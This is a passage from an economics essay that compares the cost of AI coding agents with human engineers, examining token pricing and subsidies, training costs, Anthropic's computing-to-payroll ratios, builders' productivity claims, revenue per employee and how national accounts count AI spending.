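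However, *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) found that prices for leading models had dropped and then risen again by spring 2026. Subsidies can also drive the competition that keeps prices low. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) concludes that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders cover the gap. If the lenders stopped, those prices would probably rise, and other model builders would have less reason to keep theirs low.

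Cheaper inference is a better reason to expect low prices to last, because it doesn't depend on investors. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier, while its cost of serving tokens rose by 135%. This implies that the serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents. Part of the improvement could come from selling models with higher margins, but Anthropic could now cut its prices sharply and still cover the cost of serving customers.

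Zitron objects that inference has become more expensive overall because newer models use more tokens. A task does sometimes cost more for this reason, as with Fable 5.1, and a firm should budget for that. But the cost of a task can rise this way without any subsidy ending.

Open-weight models limit how much a price increase could cost a firm. Dubach cites Qwen 3.5-35B, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet. Zitron quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Detail, a bug-finding startup, moved 90% of its workload from Claude and Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese model family.

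Such a model is useful as a fallback even if it is worse. In the earlier example, an accepted task cost $161, with $15 of tokens per attempt and 70% of attempts accepted. Suppose an open-weight model uses $1 of tokens per attempt, but the engineer accepts only half of the attempts. An accepted task then costs $189, which is $28 more. The firm would switch to the open-weight model once the better model's tokens cost more than about $34 per attempt, so a price increase could add at most $28 to the cost of an accepted task.

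Zitron replies that nobody has shown that companies can host these models profitably. If current hosting prices are too low, the fallback would cost more than $1, but tokens are such a small part of the cost in this example that even $5 would add only $8 per task. A firm can also download the model and run it on its own computers, and then the developer can't raise the price or shut it down.

A firm can also go back to using engineers, but hiring and onboarding cost $45,000 per engineer in the earlier estimate, and two months of severance pay would add about $22,000. The firm that saves $51,700 a year by dismissing an engineer would need about 16 months of savings to pay for reversing the decision. If prices rise before then, it would have done better to keep the engineer.

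Rehiring could cost more than this if many firms try it at once or if the engineer was the only person who understood an old system. A firm can keep the option open more cheaply by not replacing people who leave, or by keeping enough engineers to run the most important systems without an agent. It may also be able to fix its token price for a while. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering business customers lower rates for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such a contract protects the firm against a price increase, but commits it to the minimum spend even if a cheaper model appears.

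The firm can forecast the remaining risk and budget for it. If it sees a 25% chance that its $60,000 token bill will double next year, the expected increase is $15,000, or less if it could switch to another model. It can base that forecast on the builder's losses, competition and the cost of inference. Adding a share of the training cost instead would give a number with no clear connection to next year's price.

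### The parallel with an engineer's education

Engineers also need expensive training before they can work. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith compared an educated worker to an expensive machine and argued that the worker's wages have to repay the cost of the education. Part of the $133,080 that the median American developer earns repays that cost. A firm that added the cost of a degree to the salary would therefore count it twice, as would a firm that added the cost of training a model to its token bill.

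Taxpayers bear some of the cost of an engineer's education, much as investors bear some of the cost of developing a model. American public schools spend roughly $16,000 a year per pupil, according to the Census Bureau. Thirteen years of school cost about $208,000, or $5,200 for each year of a 40-year career. Employers leave this out when they compare job candidates. To be consistent, anyone who adds investors' losses to the cost of an agent should also add public spending on education to the cost of an engineer.

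Most of that schooling would have taken place whatever career the student chose, so it isn't a cost of producing engineers. The extra cost is mainly the degree and the years of work the student gives up to earn it. For an engineer who already has the degree, that cost is sunk, like the cost of training a model already on sale. A government deciding how many university places to fund can still avoid the cost of future degrees, just as an investor can decline to fund the next model.

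The parallel between training a model and educating an engineer fails when more work needs doing, because each additional engineer needs a degree, while a builder can copy a trained model onto more computers. Serving another million engineers with the model takes more chips and electricity but no further training.

If a degree costs $100,000 and its holder works for 40 years, the degree costs $2,500 per year of work. A model that costs $5 billion to train and stays on sale for one year would cost $5,000 per engineer if one million engineers use it, and $1,250 if four million do. The degree's cost per engineer stays at $2,500 a year however many engineers there are. These figures don't measure how much work either kind of training produces.

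This difference favours AI when a society is choosing between using an existing model more widely and educating more engineers, because the engineers' education is a marginal cost of the extra work and the model's training is not. The advantage shrinks if the model needs an expensive replacement every few months, since the replacements also count as costs. An engineer can learn a new programming language on the job, but a released model's weights stay fixed until the developer pays to train it further.

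The two subsidies also carry different risks. Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why employers are reluctant to pay for general skills that workers can take to another firm. Students, families and governments therefore pay for most of them, and governments don't normally charge later employers. A model builder's investors, however, expect to recover their money from the model's customers. A firm that buys tokens from a loss-making builder therefore has some reason to expect the price to change, while an employer has little reason to fear that past public spending on its engineers' schooling will cause a sudden jump in wages.

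## Comparing firms that build models with firms that use them

Training costs can also enter the comparison by accident. Someone might estimate how much AI an engineer at a leading lab uses by dividing the lab's computing bill by the number of staff, although most of that bill has little to do with how those engineers write code.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 engineers, who use the same model in the same way. One firm buys access at list price. The other built the model and spent $200 million on training this year.

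| | User | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' usage at list price | $2 million | $2 million |
| What that usage costs the firm | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| Training | None | $200 million |
| All AI computing | $2 million | $200.8 million |
| All AI computing per engineer | $20,000 | $2,008,000 |

When training costs are included, the firm that builds the model seems to spend a hundred times as much on AI per engineer as the firm that uses it, even though engineers at both firms work the same way. The builder spends 60% less on usage alone because it doesn't charge itself a profit margin.

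The $2 million figure also changes for reasons unrelated to the engineers' work. It doubles if the builder spends another $200 million on serving customers, and halves if the builder instead hires 100 more engineers.

### Catanzaro's remark about his team

Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at Nvidia, told Axios that "for my team" the cost of computing is "far beyond the costs of the employees". Training neural networks is a large part of such a team's work. For *Megatron-LM* (2019), Catanzaro and five colleagues used 512 of Nvidia's chips to train a language model. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many chips for a year would cost about $9 million, while 20 average American developers cost about $4 million. A team like this can spend twice as much on computing as on people even if nobody on the team uses a coding agent.

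PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond* says the remark could refer to total spending or to the cost of an average worker's output, but probably means total spending, which seems right. If the team spent $10 million on training and experiments, $400,000 on coding agents and $4 million on pay, the remark would be true, but the agents would cost a tenth as much as the people.

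Nvidia also makes its own chips, so its teams' computing costs depend on how much it charges them for those chips. If Nvidia keeps 75% of a chip's price as gross profit, a $30,000 chip costs it $7,500 to produce. Charging a team the full price instead of the production cost would make the team's hardware look four times as expensive.

Rogelberg presented the remark as a sign that AI costs technology companies more than their employees do, and cited a 2024 MIT study as support. According to Rogelberg, the study found that automation would save money in only 23% of roles where vision is central to the work. The study was about the savings from automating jobs, but Catanzaro's team may not have been trying to automate anyone's job, so neither claim supports the other.

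### Tunguz's ratio of 2.3

Tunguz writes that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on computing, or $515,000 per engineer, compared with the ratio of 0.4 he calculates for the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data. The 2.3 comes from a Goldman Sachs report, which Tunguz describes as giving a typical ratio for "AI-native firms like Anthropic". He gets the $515,000 by multiplying 2.3 by $224,000, his estimate of what a senior engineer costs at software companies generally, so it does not measure what Anthropic spends per engineer.

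Tunguz also does the calculation with different inputs, dividing about $10 billion of computing in 2026 among 5,000 employees. That is $2 million each, compared with pay of at least $500,000. At $500,000, the ratio of computing to pay would be about four, not 2.3. For the ratio to be 2.3, the average employee would have to cost about $870,000.

Anthropic's prospectus, published four months later, showed $8.9 billion in computing costs for the first half of 2026. According to Sacra, the total reached $18.8 billion by the end of September. Tunguz's $10 billion figure for the year was therefore far too low.

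Total payroll is harder to find, but the published figures set limits on it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that stock-based pay for about 5,300 employees came to $2.2 billion in the first half. Payroll must have been between that amount and the $8.0 billion that Anthropic spent on everything except computing.

| What counts as payroll | Payroll, first half of 2026 | Computing as a multiple of payroll |
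|---|---|---|
| Everything except computing | $8.0 billion | 1.1 |
| Stock pay, plus an assumed $400,000 a year each in cash and benefits | $3.3 billion | 2.7 |
| Stock pay only | $2.2 billion | 4.1 |
| Tunguz's $500,000 a year each | $1.3 billion | 6.8 |

The true ratio was between 1.1 and 4.1, so 2.3 could be about right. Tunguz's pay figure is too low, since stock alone averaged about $830,000 a year per employee. Stock pay also makes the ratio unstable, because the shares a company grants may cost more when its valuation rises. The ratio then falls even if the company's computing use and headcount stay the same.

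The prospectus also has a ratio that is easy to confuse with this one. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a "compute efficiency" of 2.08 for the second quarter. This is revenue divided by computing costs, with payroll not involved, so a higher number is better for Anthropic.

Even an exact ratio of computing to payroll would be a poor guide to how Anthropic's engineers work, because the computing bill also covers serving customers, training models and running experiments. Suppose every employee used $250,000 of tokens a year at list price, the amount Jensen Huang suggested for an engineer paid $500,000. If serving those tokens cost 15% of list price, Anthropic would have spent about $99 million on its staff's usage in the first half of 2026, or roughly 1% of its computing bill.

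The real share could be higher. When an agent designs an experiment and runs it on a thousand chips, Anthropic could count the computing as either an engineer's AI usage or research, and its published figures don't separate the two.

In the most aggressive of Tunguz's three scenarios, the rest of the software market reaches Anthropic's ratio by 2029, with an AI bill of $596,000 per engineer. Anthropic's ratio isn't evidence that a bank or a payroll company will spend that much, since neither trains a model or serves one to millions of outside users. Either could conceivably do so if agents became good enough to justify it.

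Some firms fall between the two groups. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Cursor therefore pays to refine a model and to serve its own customers, though it didn't pay for the original training. Dividing its AI spending by its number of engineers would mislead in much the same way as it does for Anthropic.

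### What it costs a builder to use its own model

The two-firm example assumed that serving the model to its own engineers costs the builder $0.8 million. The actual cost depends on what would otherwise happen to the servers.

| The builder's situation | Cost of its engineers' usage |
|---|---|
| Servers it has already paid for are idle | About $0.1 million, mostly electricity |
| It rents servers for them on ordinary contracts | $0.8 million |
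| It rents servers for them at short notice, for 50% more | $1.2 million |
| It can't get more servers and turns customers away | $2 million in lost sales |

In the last case, if the customers would have bought through a cloud marketplace that keeps 20%, the loss is only $1.6 million. The loss is smaller still if customers wait until the servers are available, or if they have subscriptions and keep paying the same fee.

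Anthropic seems to have been close to the third case in the summer of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. If it could have rented less by limiting its own engineers' usage, that usage cost the short-term rate, even if it ran on servers with cheaper contracts. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this short-term capacity with its own, cheaper dedicated infrastructure, which would also lower the cost of internal use.

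A builder also has to decide what to charge its own teams. Jack Hirshleifer showed in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) that a company should generally charge its divisions the marginal cost of what they use, which equals the market price if the company could sell the same thing in a competitive market. Suppose an agent run has a list price of $15 and costs $6 to serve, and an engineer expects $10 of benefit from it. If the engineer's team has to pay list price, it will turn down the run, even though the company would gain $4 from it when the servers have spare capacity. But if internal use is free and the servers are full, the engineer will start runs worth $2 that displace $15 sales.

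A builder's engineers should use more AI than a customer's engineers, even if both groups get the same benefit from it, because internal use is often cheap. The next table gives invented benefits for one engineer, which shrink as usage grows.

| Yearly usage at list price | Added benefit | Cost to the user | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Second $10,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
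| Third $10,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Fourth $10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The firm that uses models should stop at $20,000, and the firm that builds them at $30,000. If the firm that uses models copied the builder's usage, it would lose $3,000 per engineer.

List prices also overstate what a builder's public demonstrations cost it. The tokens for the Bun rewrite had a list price of $165,000, but at the 40% serving cost assumed here, they would have cost a builder $66,000. In another case, described by Sacra, about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. Even at Claude Fable 5.1's price for fresh input, $10 per million tokens, that comes to only $2,100.

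### Builders' reports of their own productivity

Anthropic says in its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, that its productivity gains may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching that point would trigger extra safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for managing dangerous abilities in its models.

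The statement appears among the risks that Anthropic has to disclose to investors, so it isn't ordinary marketing. But it rests on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and it concerns the pace of research, not the cost. Anthropic also spent 4.3 times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. More computing would have sped up its research even if no engineer had used an agent, so Anthropic would have to separate the two effects before attributing the faster pace to AI.

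PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. PitchBook calls this the "strongest internal validation" of what Anthropic sells to businesses.

An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in useful software. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers, for example, found a 17-fold increase in lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. The 80% figure is even less informative about output, because it would be the same if the engineers could have written Claude's code just as quickly themselves.

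The choice of years also affects the comparison. Anthropic had no commercial sales until 2023. It took in $41 million that year and $386 million in 2024. A larger share of its engineers probably worked on experiments in those years than now, and experiments may need little code. Anthropic now runs a coding agent, apps and a developer platform for thousands of companies, so its engineers would probably ship more code today even without Claude. Comparing the same teams before and after they adopted the tool would be more convincing.

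Customers also can't always use the models that produced these results. A builder's staff can work with a new model while it is still in testing, and they may have fewer restrictions. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, but only approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos. If early access were the only difference, though, customers could expect similar gains once the model went on sale.

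Engineers who join an AI company are also likely to be unusually interested in AI and good at using it. Suppose an agent triples the output of enthusiasts and raises everyone else's by half. If 80% of the builder's engineers are enthusiasts, its average output rises to 2.7 times the old level. At a customer where only 20% are, the same agent raises it to 1.8 times. Training and practice may increase the customer's share of enthusiasts, but buying the agent won't by itself give the customer the builder's result.

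Engineers at a firm that builds models can also report a failure directly to the people who train the model, and the next version may fix it. The firm can also choose which teams to describe and which measurements to publish. Sacra cites a report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, but the report doesn't give the time saved, so a reader can't tell whether the saving was large, small or never measured.

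A builder could produce much better evidence by giving a new model to half of its teams, chosen at random, several weeks before the rest. It could then publish how many accepted tasks each half completed, along with the engineers' hours and the list price of the tokens they used. Customers would still have to allow for differences in staff and code, but they could compare the builder's costs with their own.

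### Revenue per employee

AI companies also look very productive when measured by revenue per employee. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, divides the past 12 months of revenue by the latest annual headcount and puts Anthropic at $6.6 million, behind Nvidia at $7.2 million and ahead of the server maker Supermicro at $5.6 million. Tunguz cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $14 million for Anthropic. Most of the gap between the two Anthropic figures probably comes from the company's rapid growth, because its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $12.8 million per employee.

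A firm can raise its revenue per employee by buying computing instead of hiring people. Suppose two firms each sell $10 million of software a year. One employs 40 engineers at $201,700 each, and the other employs ten and buys $6 million of tokens.

| | 40 engineers | 10 engineers and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tokens | None | $6 million |
| Engineers | $8.07 million | $2.02 million |
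| Profit | $1.93 million | $1.98 million |
| Revenue per employee | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Value added per employee | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Revenue per employee is four times as high at the second firm, but its profit is only about $50,000 higher. Value added, in the last row, is revenue minus what a firm buys from other firms, which leaves the money for its own staff, lenders, taxes and owners. It better measures what the firm itself contributes than revenue does, although value added per employee also rises when tokens replace engineers.

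Revenue per employee can be much higher than value added per employee. Supermicro, for example, builds servers around chips it buys from Nvidia and others, so most of its revenue goes to suppliers. If it pays them nine-tenths of its revenue, its $5.6 million in revenue per employee becomes $560,000 in value added per employee.

Reported revenue also depends on how a company records sales through other firms. Anthropic counts the whole sale (the gross method), while OpenAI counts only its own share (the net method). Accounting rules allow both. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts OpenAI's share at about 20 cents for each dollar of tokens customers buy through a cloud company.

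Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales, leaving out their share would lower Anthropic's revenue from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion. Counting only 20 cents of each dollar of those sales, as OpenAI does, would lower it to $9.8 billion. This accounting change alone would cut revenue per employee by 40%. However, Anthropic's contracts may differ too much from OpenAI's for that method to suit them.

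Using value added avoids most of this problem, because a payment to a cloud company is either left out of revenue or subtracted as a cost. The next table shows Anthropic's estimated value added, based on first-half figures doubled to give a yearly rate and the assumption that the cloud companies keep 20%.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Per employee, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 million |
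| After computing | $2.8 million |
| After computing and cloud companies' fees | $2.2 million |

The last row is still too high because Anthropic also buys data, advertising, legal advice and much else. Value added, calculated here as payroll plus operating profit, gives a lower figure. Subtracting the $0.7 billion operating loss from the $3.3 billion payroll estimated earlier leaves about $2.6 billion, or just under $1 million a year per employee. That is still several times what an average developer costs, but about a sixth of the revenue figure.

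### Wages saved and value created

A firm that replaces engineers with AI may report the wages it saves as value created by AI. For example, a firm with $10 million of revenue might cut its payroll by $1 million and buy $300,000 of tokens to do the same work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tokens | None | $0.3 million |
| Other purchases | $2 million | $2 million |
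| Pay | $6 million | $5 million |
| Profit | $2 million | $2.7 million |
| Value added | $8 million | $7.7 million |

The owners gain $700,000 a year, but the firm's customers get the same thing as before. Value added falls by $300,000 at the firm and rises by the same amount at the model builder and its suppliers. If the dismissed engineers find equally productive jobs, the economy gains about $1 million of new work, minus what the chips and electricity could otherwise have produced. If they stay unemployed, the $700,000 is a transfer from employees to owners.

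### When a buyer gains more than it pays

Revenue can also greatly understate what AI is worth. In the two-firm example, the user pays $20,000 per engineer. If the usage is worth $50,000 to the user, its $30,000 gain, which economists call surplus, doesn't appear in the builder's revenue.

When a builder cuts its prices, surplus grows while revenue from existing usage falls. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, money its customers could keep. The usage customers added because of the lower prices was presumably worth at least a little more to them than they paid for it. A measure of AI's value based on Anthropic's revenue would have counted the price cuts as a loss.

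William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices. This is a good reason not to treat a model builder's revenue as the value of its product, but the figure is an average across the economy over half a century, so it doesn't justify estimating that value by multiplying Anthropic's revenue by 50.

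A firm that buys AI may not keep its surplus for long either. If all its rivals use the same agents, competition may force the firm to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices or better products. Each firm could then report no increase in profit from AI, even though its customers were better off.

Sometimes the surplus is negative. An employee who runs pointless agent sessions to climb a company leaderboard creates revenue for the model builder and a loss for the employer. A customer's gain can therefore be larger or smaller than its bill.

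### How national accounts count AI

National accounts, the official statistics behind GDP, treat some of this spending differently from company accounts. Statisticians count research as investment instead of an immediate expense because they expect the knowledge to be useful for years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis began treating software this way in 1999 and research and development in 2013.

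Counting research as output makes a large difference for a model builder. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic's value added in the first half of 2026 was about $2.6 billion. National accounts would also count the research it carried out for its own use, valued at what it cost. Adding just the $6.5 billion of research computing would raise the total to about $9.1 billion, or $3.4 million a year per employee. Adding the researchers' pay would raise it further.

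When research is valued at cost, a failed training run adds as much to measured investment as a successful one with the same budget. Statisticians allow for research losing value over time, but they have to assume an average rate. A model that is its developer's top model for only four months may lose value much faster.

How statisticians treat the cost of using models depends on what the firm uses them for. If it buys tokens to answer customers' emails, statisticians subtract the cost as an ordinary purchase from another firm. If its engineers use the tokens to write software that the firm will use for more than a year, statisticians count the cost, along with the engineers' pay, as investment in software.

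National accounts also value this in-house software at cost, so cheaper programming can look like a fall in investment. Suppose a firm builds a system that takes 1,000 tasks like those priced earlier, at $440 each by hand or $161 with an agent. Using the agent cuts its recorded investment from $440,000 to $161,000, although the system is the same. Statisticians can correct for this with a price index that includes the 63% fall in the cost of such software. With an index based on programmers' wages, which would miss that fall, the firm would appear to build less than half as much software as before.
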